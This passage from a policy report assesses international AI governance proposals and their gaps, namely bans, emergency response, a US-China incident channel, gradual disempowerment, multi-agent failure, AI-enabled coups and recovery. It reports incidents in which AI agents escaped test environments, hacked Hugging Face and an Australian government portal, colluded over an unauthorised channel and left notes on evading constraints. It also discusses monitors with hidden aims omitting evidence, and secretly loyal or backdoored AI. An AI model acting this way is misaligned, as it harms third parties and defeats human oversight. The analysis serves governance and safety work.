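| Enforce against non-members | Could serve | Named | Does not reach | Does not reach |

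These grades again assume that states have already set up the institution, which is a much more generous assumption here than for a scientific panel.

Scher and colleagues say a halt would also reduce misuse and geopolitical instability. It would keep criminals from getting more capable models than those already public, and a verified halt would give the United States and China less reason to race. Using force against outsiders could stop a dangerous project, but it might also start the conflict covered in the last column.

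The designs offer little protection against a gradual loss of control. Scholefield and colleagues exclude risks to jobs and equality from their review because the proposals they cover do not directly apply to those risks. In Christiano's gradual scenario, firms and ministries can hand over their decisions to AI without anyone training a model above a threshold. Under the MIRI draft, these organizations could keep using existing AI, and developers could get exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

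Prohibition could still help by limiting how much work AI can take over. If a ban kept AI well below the level at which labour's share of income collapses in the UN panel's economic scenario, firms and governments would still need people, so people would keep some bargaining power. Scher and colleagues also suggest that leaders might want solutions to unemployment and concentrated power before lifting the halt. But a ban would not make anyone take back decisions they had already delegated to AI.

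### The campaign for a ban in late 2026

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) lists supporters of a ban including former US national security adviser Susan Rice, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who once headed the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Miotti adds that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have called for binding limits, in some cases up to a ban. This support is unusually broad, but lawmakers who want "binding limits" may not agree to a research ban or air strikes.

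Miotti's own plan is milder than the MIRI draft. The United States would prohibit superintelligence at home, then form a group of countries that use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside it. He argues that people once thought nuclear non-proliferation was hopeless too, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because states kept building nuclear weapons, and he fears the building of superintelligence itself. He repeated his call in September 2026 in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in Time.

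Other proposals would slow AI development. In July 2026, six writers, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*, published a plan to spread the arrival of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, calls for measures that each country could adopt by itself: licences before development and release, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Countries would also close their markets to companies that failed basic safety requirements.

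At the UN in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's statement. But his administration is willing to restrict AI on its own terms. According to Miotti, it set up voluntary reviews of models before release and used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most capable models. These measures protect American security but leave American companies free to build superintelligence.

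China's government is more favourable to international institutions, but WAICO's announced aims don't include limiting AI development. China also signed neither the leaders' call in September nor the Paris declaration. Even if China's government wanted a halt, it would have little reason to accept one while the United States refused.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They suggest working towards it in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build confidence between states. Aguirre's market bans could start without either great power, and a large group of countries might persuade an American company to accept audits to keep its customers there. These countries would have less influence over a company that expected superintelligence to be worth more than those customers, and none over a secret military project.

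## Which lists provide for early warning, emergency response and crises between states?

Governments would use bans, licences and inspections to stop dangerous AI before it does harm. If those fail, somebody has to find out what happened, warn the next likely victims, and persuade other governments that it was not a deliberate attack. Few proposals say who would do this. OpenAI's agents caused two incidents in the summer of 2026 that can be used to check how soon the proposed bodies could have acted.

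### The three tasks

In the Institute for Law & AI survey, Maas and Villalobos give the stabilisation and emergency-response model three tasks: reducing shared vulnerabilities, warning governments and coordinating their response, and keeping relations between states stable.

Work on vulnerabilities happens before an emergency. Central banks, finance ministries and regulators meet in the Financial Stability Board to look for weaknesses that could let trouble spread from one bank to many. An AI equivalent might find out how many countries' hospitals rely on the same model, or which government websites an AI agent could break into.

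The 1986 nuclear convention requires states to warn others of a nuclear accident, and the World Health Organization can declare a public health emergency of international concern. After a nuclear accident, other countries can also measure the radiation that crosses their borders. But if an AI agent enters a computer in another country, the owner may not notice, so the warning may have to come from the company that runs the agent.

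Steadying relations between governments means keeping them from mistaking an accident for an attack. The precedent usually cited is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships that operated dangerously close to each other.

### Who has proposed what

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman comes closest to proposing a full emergency service. According to the Institute for Law & AI, his International Artificial Intelligence Agency would enforce a red line against weapons without meaningful human control and against AI systems that nobody could control or contain. It would also trace those responsible for "rogue" AI, run a clearinghouse for information about such systems, and give early notice of emergencies. Chesterman would have a board of governors oversee the agency year-round, as the IAEA does. That is sensible for an emergency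 body, since the wait for an annual conference of members would average six months.

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, an AI entrepreneur, propose a Geotechnology Stability Board that would coordinate national regulators and international standards bodies. It would try to stop technology companies from escaping rules by moving between countries. It could also govern open-source AI and block uploads of highly dangerous models. The power to block uploads could matter a great deal, but the Board would depend on tests run by others to know that a model was dangerous before its developer published it.

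Paul Scharre, Michael Horowitz and other defence analysts discuss an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement for military AI. States might mark their autonomous weapons, keep them out of certain areas, and limit the use of AI in nuclear operations. The agreement is meant to reduce both accidents and doubt about what people intended. If an unmanned boat rams a foreign patrol ship, for example, the ship's government has to guess whether an admiral ordered it. The agreement would not create a separate organisation, so no neutral investigators would establish what the boat had done and why.

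The survey also describes two smaller ideas. Sepasspour suggests a safety unit within an existing standards body, inspired partly by the early-warning system for food safety at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Gutierrez, who wants alerts like Interpol's red notices, would let developers contest an alert before an arbitration board, since a mistaken alert could otherwise ruin a company.

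Several proposals since 2024, including those of the World Internet Conference and Chatham House, mention emergencies but give few details. A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal, wants the body suggested in the Finnish and Norwegian call to have mandatory risk registries and an emergency mechanism.

The same article points to the voting rule in the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, under which members approve each assessment of a country by consensus minus one, so that country cannot block the result alone. A similar rule for AI emergencies would prevent a government from vetoing a finding against one of its own developers, which the United States and China could do under the MIRI draft treaty.

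### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Around 9 July, an agent tried to break out of its closed test environment, according to the Reuters report *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had hacked it. OpenAI's staff found clues in their own logs over the following weekend, and the two companies first spoke on or around 20 July, after Hugging Face had already called the FBI. OpenAI said the report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

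There may have been an earlier warning. Three people told Reuters that an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were connected to the attack.

The second incident had happened three weeks earlier, on 18 June, and no one noticed at the time. An unreleased OpenAI model, researching public spending on medicines in an internal test, got around the blocks on the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. OpenAI discovered this in August, when the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review earlier training and testing. The review also found activity on the websites of three other Australian public bodies, though not all of it was clearly unauthorised, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI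 says it has found no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records.

OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September, 83 days after it happened. (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives 84 because it combines the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email.) The table below uses Australian dates from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

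| What people knew | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had noticed the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knew, but the Australian government did not | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Services Australia had the email, but the prime minister's office did not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister during that time, on 1 September, but they did not discuss the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on Guardian Australia.

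OpenAI then emailed a public inbox for security tips. Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, checked the inbox once a day, and staff read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, rated the incident "low" in impact, informed the national signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until 19 September, because Services Australia had been treating it as an ordinary security problem.

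A duty to notify the victim within one day would have cut 28 of these 92 days. The government could have cut most of the last nine days by giving developers a staffed phone line. Neither reform would have shortened the longest delay, the 54 days before OpenAI noticed anything.

OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment on 16 September, along with six other incidents. Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track" before publication. Giving the owner time to repair a security flaw is a good reason to delay publishing it, but not to delay telling the owner. Services Australia also wanted secrecy, and its head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. An international clearinghouse would therefore need to handle some reports confidentially, or both companies and governments would be slow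 to use it.

### Which body would have acted, and on whose report?

The next table shows the estimated earliest date each kind of institution could have acted, assuming states had already set it up with the powers its designers want.

| Institution | Function | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Publish a special brief | After 16 July, from the victim's public post | After 23 September, from the prime minister's announcement |
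| UN policy dialogue | Share incidents voluntarily | At the next meeting, if the US government chose to | At the next meeting, if Australia chose to |
| Certification body | Audit the American regulator | After 21 July, from OpenAI's public disclosure | After 23 September, from the announcement |
| Evaluators inside the company | Monitor compliance | From 9 July, from the company's logs | From 18 June, from the logs |
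| Joint safety laboratory | Study how the agents escaped | After 21 July, with OpenAI's data | After OpenAI shared its data |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Find and repair security flaws | Before the attack, from its own search | Before the breach, from its own search |
| Treaty with halt orders | Make the developer pause | About 20 July, from OpenAI | 12 August, from OpenAI |
| Chesterman's agency | Investigate and notify governments | 16 July, from the victim | 12 August if OpenAI had a duty to report, otherwise 10 September |

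The dates for inside evaluators are very optimistic. OpenAI's staff had the logs and noticed nothing for over a week in one case and almost eight weeks in the other. Four people familiar with the company's practices told Satter and colleagues its tests generate so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. A few outsiders would have the same difficulty unless they had better tools.

Most of the other institutions would have acted only after the victim or the developer reported the incident. In the Hugging Face incident the victim noticed first, so Chesterman's investigators could have started on 16 July and perhaps identified OpenAI up to four days before it identified itself. The same investigators would have had no reason to start in Australia, where the victim noticed nothing. The Collaborative would not have needed a report, but it would have had to find these particular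 flaws among all the others on the internet.

A clearinghouse would have been more useful than the table suggests. OpenAI found the Australian breach only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search its old records. An international body could share each such lesson with every developer and ask them all to search their own records at once. It would have many incidents to report, since Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all said that their agents broke into other companies' systems during safety tests, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026).

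The Geotechnology Stability Board could have organised the same search through national regulators. The Autonomous Incidents Agreement would not have applied to either case, because neither agent was military. Yet Australia is an American ally, and its government could fairly easily believe that nobody at OpenAI had ordered the breach, whereas a rival government might not have believed it.

### A direct line between Washington and Beijing

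On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he had proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. President Trump and President Xi then met in Washington. US officials had announced plans for an incident line before the talks began, but the two presidents reached no formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

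The White House afterwards announced a channel for calming serious incidents and a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. It did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

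On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes the channel as a direct way for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

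Chinese official accounts are more general. In September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a story from the Xinhua news agency, described the AI talks as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. In November, Xinhua quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

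It is unclear whether the follow-up took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue. But the Reuters report on Bessent's account of the trip, published by The Straits Times as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, covers only what the leaders agreed and mentions no separate session.

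### What would count as an incident?

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree about the likely threshold for using the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country.

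The Medicare breach would pass Triolo's test but fail Chan's because it did little damage. It was still an important warning about loss of control, since an agent that works around the blocks on a statistics website might do the same at a power company. A threshold based on damage would exclude the cases in which people could learn this while little harm has been done.

Triolo's threshold would also produce many more alerts. OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of runs. If one run in a million looked suspicious, a billion runs would yield a thousand alerts, and officials would soon stop reading them carefully. Australia's tips inbox, which attracts hoaxes, already has this problem on a small scale. The two governments could reduce it by sending routine cases to technical staff and keeping the urgent line for a few others. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, proposes telling the leaders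 quickly about any incident that affects the command of nuclear weapons.

Suppose that in June 2026 the OpenAI model had entered a Chinese health ministry's website instead. Chinese investigators find the traces in July and ask Washington for an explanation. American officials truthfully reply that they know nothing, because OpenAI has not yet looked. In September they have to admit that an American AI was responsible, which makes their July answer look like a lie. Triolo argues that both governments first need laws that make companies report serious incidents. Such laws would not have helped before 12 August, so in July American officials could have used the channel only to promise an investigation.

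China would then have to believe the explanation. A government caught spying might also blame an AI, and the channel gives neither side a way to check such a claim. Neutral investigators like those in Chesterman's agency would be more credible, but they would need OpenAI's logs. Triolo warns that even the planned channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

Military hotlines also have a discouraging history. China suspended one with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and the two countries made little use of it after restoring it in November 2023, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Governments are most tempted to cut a hotline during the kind of crisis the hotline was meant for. Still, officials from both defence ministries met in Washington on 2–3 November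 2026 to discuss crisis communication. Regular meetings like this may make a hotline harder to abandon, because the people at each end know each other.

### Keeping people in military decisions

Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which goes beyond communication. The two governments did not put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and nobody has defined "major" or proposed a way to check compliance.

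Keeping such a promise could prevent the version of Critch's automated war story in which the systems retaliate on their own, but not the one in which misinformed officers give the order. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council similarly told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

The Autonomous Incidents Agreement would fit well with the leaders' promise. Markings, exclusion zones and limits on nuclear uses are specific enough for the other side to see at least some violations, and a direct line would let governments discuss a violation before responding.

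### The Security Council

On 23 September, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei addressed the UN Security Council. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach in New York the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

The Security Council could help in an AI emergency because it can meet at short notice and its decisions can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution. If Australia had asked the Council to make OpenAI suspend its agents, the United States could have blocked the request alone. Australia could still have used a Council meeting to present the facts to other governments. The Council would be more useful when an incident begins in a country without a veto, or when the United States and China agree.

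In the IPS Journal article, the former OECD official criticises the briefing for relying on technology executives. Apart from the member states' representatives, Yoshua Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry. Many Council members said that the Council's work should not intrude on other UN agencies. The article complains that putting everyone in charge leaves no one responsible. This complaint is supported by the Australian case, in which a company wrote to a tips inbox because no government had told it whom to call.

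### Is an international response too slow?

Maas and Villalobos themselves raise the main objection to emergency response, which is that governments may be far too slow to organise countermeasures once someone has deployed a misaligned system. The incidents of 2026 support this objection. The attack on Hugging Face had been over for several days when OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. News of the Medicare breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, about a third of the nine months in which AI overtakes humans in *AI 2027*. These agents also made little effort to stay hidden for long, compared with a system like Agent-4.

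A developer may also use AI to write the warning. OpenAI's legal and security teams used AI to draft parts of the email to Services Australia, according to Antena 3. People checked the final text, and there is no sign that the AI distorted anything. But no human team can read billions of runs, so software has to select which ones people read. If that software had the same hidden aims as the system under review, it could leave out important evidence.

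A slow response can still be worthwhile, because many incidents stop short of a takeover. Neither event of 2026 gave an AI any lasting power. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to inform victims immediately and to monitor training more closely. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. He said it had learnt "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Prompt, public reports of small failures could alarm people enough to act before a large one occurs.

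That reply is partly right, but it relies on incidents that somebody detected. An AI system that behaves well until it can take power would not produce a series of small break-ins first. The known cases also involved agents that were trying to finish a task or cheat on a test. Developers may learn from them how to build better test environments, but little about a system that seeks power.

Emergency response is therefore a poor defence once a takeover has begun, which is a good reason to act on the failures that come before it. The response would be faster if an alert had automatic consequences. For example, a treaty could require a developer to suspend the system involved until outside investigators had seen the logs, so that governments did not have to negotiate during the emergency. The IPS Journal article notes that governments quickly created the International Energy Agency after the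 oil shocks of the 1970s. They could do that because they were still in charge, as they would not be after a takeover.

### Verdicts

| Function | Misuse | Fast takeover | Gradual loss of control | Multipolar conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce shared vulnerabilities | Could serve | Could serve | Could serve | Could serve |
| Warn and coordinate a response | Named | Could serve | Does not reach | Could serve |
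| Steady relations between states | Does not reach | Does not reach | Does not reach | Named, between states |

Warning and coordination suit **misuse** best. The Future of Life Institute lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among the emergencies it has in mind. Once warned of an attack, defenders in other countries can repair the flaw before criminals use it again. A warning helps less after the release of an engineered pathogen, though health authorities could still use it to limit the spread.

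Chesterman's red line includes uncontrollable AI, but in the survey's account he does not describe a **fast takeover** within months. His agency could help if earlier incidents led governments to require stronger controls, or if an alert forced a developer to suspend a system before it gained much power. Repairing vulnerable networks might slow an AI trying to spread. The planned channel between Washington and Beijing would not let either government verify that the other had paused, so it would do little about the rivalry that kept OpenBrain's committee from stopping.

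In a **gradual loss of control**, no event would set off an alarm. A stability board could still check for dangerous dependence, for example by asking whether a country's hospitals and banks could operate for a month without AI. Such checks might prevent the sudden collapse that Christiano describes as following years of growing reliance on AI, but they would not give people back any decisions that AI had taken over.

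For **multipolar conflict**, the Autonomous Incidents Agreement and the US–China channel address the danger that governments will misread an accident. They could prevent a war that neither side wants if the governments learn of the accident in time and believe each other. They would not stop either side from racing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

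## Which scenarios does no list cover?

The matrix below combines the grades from the earlier sections, with one row for each type of body. Where a type includes several functions, the cell shows the best grade among them. "Between states" means the grade covers rivalry among governments but not harmful interaction among AI systems.

| Institutional model | Misuse | Fast takeover | Gradual loss of control | Multipolar conflict |
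|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Named | Could serve | Could serve | Named, between states |
| The UN advisory body's seven recommendations | Could serve | Does not reach | Could serve | Named, between states |
| Standards, certification and inspection | Named | Could serve | Could serve | Named, between states |
| Joint safety research | Named | Could serve | Could serve | Could serve, between AI systems |
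| Shared access to AI | Named | Could serve | Does not reach | Named, between states |
| Bans, halts and monopolies | Named | Named | Could serve | Named, between states |
| Emergency response | Named | Could serve | Could serve | Named, between states |

Gradual loss of control is the only scenario with no "named" entry in its column, and the column still overstates how well the proposals cover it. Apart from the UN recommendations, the rows combine 14 separate functions, nine of which do not cover gradual loss of control. Only two of the 14 do not cover a fast takeover, two do not cover multipolar conflict, and one does not cover misuse.

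A reader might dispute three of the cells. In one, the UN recommendations get a lower grade for fast takeover than a scientific panel alone does, because they are a complete plan without binding rules. Someone who expects states to add such rules later could reasonably raise the grade.

The rating "could serve" is generous for standards as a response to gradual loss of control, because it depends on a standard that limits which decisions people may hand over to AI, and none of the proposals contains one. A reader who expects the United States and China to fight over a suspected secret data centre would also give bans a lower rating than "named" for multipolar conflict.

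### Gradual loss of control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes this scenario in detail and proposes remedies, so it is a good test of the lists. It begins with two reasons why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that economies and governments need people. Workers have received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

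Capable AI would gradually weaken this dependence. Companies that replace staff with AI would outcompete those that insist on human oversight, because AI works faster and developers can copy it cheaply. As wages shrank, consumers would have less influence over what companies produce. Governments would tax AI profits instead of workers, and might come to resemble "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil and can ignore their citizens. AI police and soldiers would not refuse orders. Elections might continue, but governments would lose less by ignoring the results.

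Kulveit and colleagues argue that when governments correct the economy, or voters correct governments, they can move the problem elsewhere. If the state pays everyone an income from AI profits, people can buy food again, but they now rely on a state that no longer needs them. Companies would also use their growing wealth to lobby against limits on AI.

In the milder outcome, people are rich but have little say. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford to live. Both outcomes could happen even if each AI system does exactly what its user asks.

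Kulveit and colleagues propose four groups of responses. The table matches each group to the nearest function on the lists.

| Response | Examples | Nearest function |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the loss of influence | AI's share of GDP; the share of major company decisions that AI makes; the complexity of laws | Scientific assessment |
| Limit AI's influence | Human oversight of critical decisions; limits on AI owning assets; taxes on AI revenue | Standards, if states wrote one for this |
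| Strengthen human influence | Faster and more representative democratic processes; laws people can understand; AI delegates that argue for a person's interests | None |
| Align whole societies, not just single AI systems | Research on how people can keep their influence in institutions that include AI | Joint safety research, in part |

The second group would act directly on the trend that the first would only describe, and Kulveit and colleagues say its success depends on international coordination. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One keeps people in charge of important decisions and grows by 2% a year, while the other automates those decisions and grows by 5%. After 20 years, the second economy is about 1.8 times as large as the first. The slower-growing country may then have to automate too, or the most powerful states may be those whose citizens have the least influence.

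No list in the matrix has a function for taxing AI revenue or limiting what AI may own. The closest ideas are the UN advisory body's footnote about tracing every AI system's effects to a legally responsible person, and Chesterman's red line against weapons without meaningful human control. Neither would keep people involved in running an ordinary company or ministry.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario is implausible because Kulveit and colleagues rely too much on technology to explain social change. He argues that they describe a society that moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and that they include only feedback that makes the problem worse. He expects people to organise for and against AI, and countries to adopt it at different speeds. He also suggests that the expectation of advanced AI might cause an upheaval before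 the AI exists, which he calls a "social singularity", much as customers in a bank run can cause a bank to fail because they believe it will.

Jedlička is right that *Gradual Disempowerment* says little about how strong the resistance might be. The paper does consider opposing forces, but mostly to argue that they could fail. For example, a government with advanced AI might predict protests and stop them early. More importantly, resistance in one country does not remove competition from others. If a popular movement won strict limits on automation in Germany, German companies would still face rivals without such limits. Strong resistance would make the catastrophe less likely, but it would also make an international rule more useful, because the rule could protect what a national movement had won.

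A second objection is that the remedies are domestic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that managing this risk depends largely on how a society absorbs AI and meets people's needs, which is mainly the job of labour, tax and welfare policy. The objection is convincing for measures that barely affect growth. A country can keep human judges in its courts, for example, without losing much trade. But it is weak for measures that would greatly reduce growth, because competition between countries would undermine them.

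States could also extend an existing function, for example by using Trager and colleagues' certification scheme to enforce a limit on AI ownership or delegation. This seems to be the best answer, and it makes the gap smaller because states would need a new rule more than a new kind of body.

But the rule would be hard to write. One open question Kulveit and colleagues list is how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. For example, a manager who approves 500 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, yet an inspector would find a human signature on every one.

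### AI systems with different owners

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail:

- In miscoordination, agents share a goal but do not manage to cooperate. Two self-driving cars both want to avoid a crash, for instance, but follow incompatible rules about who goes first.
- In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as rival military systems might.
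- In collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete, such as pricing systems that keep prices high.

Making each agent obey its owner does not solve these problems, because the owners may want incompatible things. Small errors can also add up. If a job passes through 20 agents in a row and each handles it correctly 99% of the time, about 18% of jobs go wrong somewhere, assuming the errors are independent and nobody catches them. Yet developers mostly test their systems in isolation. Testing every pair among 50 widely used agents takes 1,225 tests, compared with 50 for testing each agent alone.

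Hammond and colleagues suggest identity numbers for agents, ways to undo an agent's actions, records of which AI systems depend on which, and restrictions like the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices move too far. They also want clearer liability rules. If neither the developer nor the user of an agent intended a harm or should have expected it, perhaps neither is liable.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) opens with the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately, but they found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them took part in the break-in. Törnberg proposes placing matched groups of agents under different rules to see which rules keep a group both capable and under human direction. He warns that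 rules made for people may not work on agents, since a threat to its reputation means little to an agent that its operator can copy or replace.

OpenAI owned all the agents in that incident, so it is not an example of harm involving agents with different owners, but it does suggest how hard such a case would be to investigate. OpenAI could search its own records. If the agents had belonged to ten companies in five countries, each company would have held only part of the record, and some might have refused to share their part. Törnberg would require records of what agents do and an identifiable person or organisation behind each agent, but his institutions are sets of rules for agents and do not include an international investigator.

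There is a strong case that this is not a real gap. Companies have a commercial reason to agree on how agents communicate, because they want their agents to work with other companies' agents. Financial regulators already deal with automated trading. The international standards function could cover the rest, and the UN's scientific panel has already listed miscoordination, conflict and collusion as risks. The network of national AI institutes could also arrange joint tests, which developers may otherwise avoid for fear of revealing secrets.

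This argument is mostly convincing for ordinary commerce. The lists already include a suitable function that only needs to be applied to groups of agents, so this would probably be the easiest of the four gaps to close. Two parts of the gap would remain. Hammond and colleagues expect companies to provide too little incident reporting and monitoring, since these benefit everyone but earn little money. Rival armed forces are also unlikely to test their agents together. The Autonomous Incidents Agreement could help after two military systems clashed, but neither side would learn from it beforehand how the systems would react to each other.

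### Using AI to seize power

A coup today requires soldiers who obey and officials who keep working. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could make such people unnecessary. A leader could command an AI workforce loyal only to him. Someone could build secret loyalties, which might be hard to detect, into AI systems that other people relied on. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI better than any human expert at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

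*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how this could start in a company. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next AI system before anyone else, and some of them begin to use it for their own ends. An army that relies on AI would offer another route. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several ways to take over the AI that controls such an army, including backdoors, instructions from insiders and cyberattacks. A successful hacker would gain control of the weapons, and their owner could no longer use them.

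According to the same work, one country or company could come to dominate the rest without a coup. If growth keeps accelerating, a small lead gets larger even when everyone follows the same path. Suppose each country's economy takes eight years to double, then four, then two, then one, and country A is a year ahead of country B. Early on, A's economy is about 9% larger than B's. When B begins its one-year doubling, A's economy is twice as large.

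Using AI to seize power is deliberate harm, so it belongs in the misuse column, which the lists cover best. But nearly all the functions in that column depend on governments and developers wanting to stop the attacker. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the same research, names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup.

Under the coverage test, the existing designs do not cover a case in which the president of a certified country orders a contractor to make the army's AI loyal to him personally. International auditors check the national regulator, which answers to the president. He can declare the project military, which puts it outside the scheme, or expel the auditors. Other governments could withdraw the country's certificate, but he controls the evidence they would need, and some may not want foreigners to examine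 their own armies. If he succeeds, he chooses the country's next delegate to the organisation.

They could be useful if the plotters worked in a company, because the threatened government would want help. An inspector with access to unreleased models might discover the secret loyalty, and evaluators free to publish could warn people outside the company.

A research monopoly could make the danger worse by giving its leaders the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. The Institute for Law & AI survey cites a similar warning from Howard, who thinks central control over frontier AI would favour already powerful labs, as well as malicious people willing to steal models. The builders of a joint laboratory could reduce the danger by giving each of several governments the power to switch it off.

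The best argument against calling this a gap is that the remedies are domestic, and a parliament, a court or a rival supplier is much closer to the danger than an international agency. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share advanced AI with several groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee AI projects more closely and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

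That argument is mostly right, but governments must adopt these protections while their leaders still accept limits on their power, and a later leader could remove them. International bodies can help most at that early stage. States could agree to let foreign evaluators check important AI systems for secret loyalties, using much the same methods used to search for hidden goals acquired in training. Shared access to AI could give smaller countries a second supplier. Neither measure would help much once a head of state controlled an army that could operate without human soldiers.

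### Recovery after a partial loss of control

Suppose hospitals, ports and tax offices in 30 countries use the same AI model, and its developer discovers that the model has been pursuing its own aims. Keeping it running would be dangerous, but switching it off everywhere could stop essential services. Governments could not safely use the model to plan its own removal, and they would have to isolate it, keep hospitals open without it, reverse the payments and permissions it had arranged, and find a replacement people could trust.

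The emergency bodies would warn governments about the model, and a treaty with halt orders could make the developer stop training it. None of the lists in the matrix puts anyone in charge of the months that follow. It would help to have ways to undo an agent's actions and to make critical systems fail gradually instead of all at once, as Hammond and colleagues suggest, but both would have to be in place before the failure.

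Waiting also makes recovery harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and students to stop investing in human skills once they think AI will take over the work. If careers in a profession last 40 years, its members' ages are evenly spread and nobody new enters, a quarter of them will have retired after ten years and half after twenty. A country could then be unable to replace its AI with people, even if it had the legal right to, because nobody would know how to do the job.

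Someone might object that preparing for recovery wastes effort, because nobody could recover after a complete takeover, and ordinary technicians can restore the systems after a small incident. Hospitals and tax offices also belong in national emergency plans. Any necessary international work could fit under the function of reducing shared vulnerabilities, since the proposed check on whether a country's hospitals could operate for a month without AI already tests the country's ability to recover.

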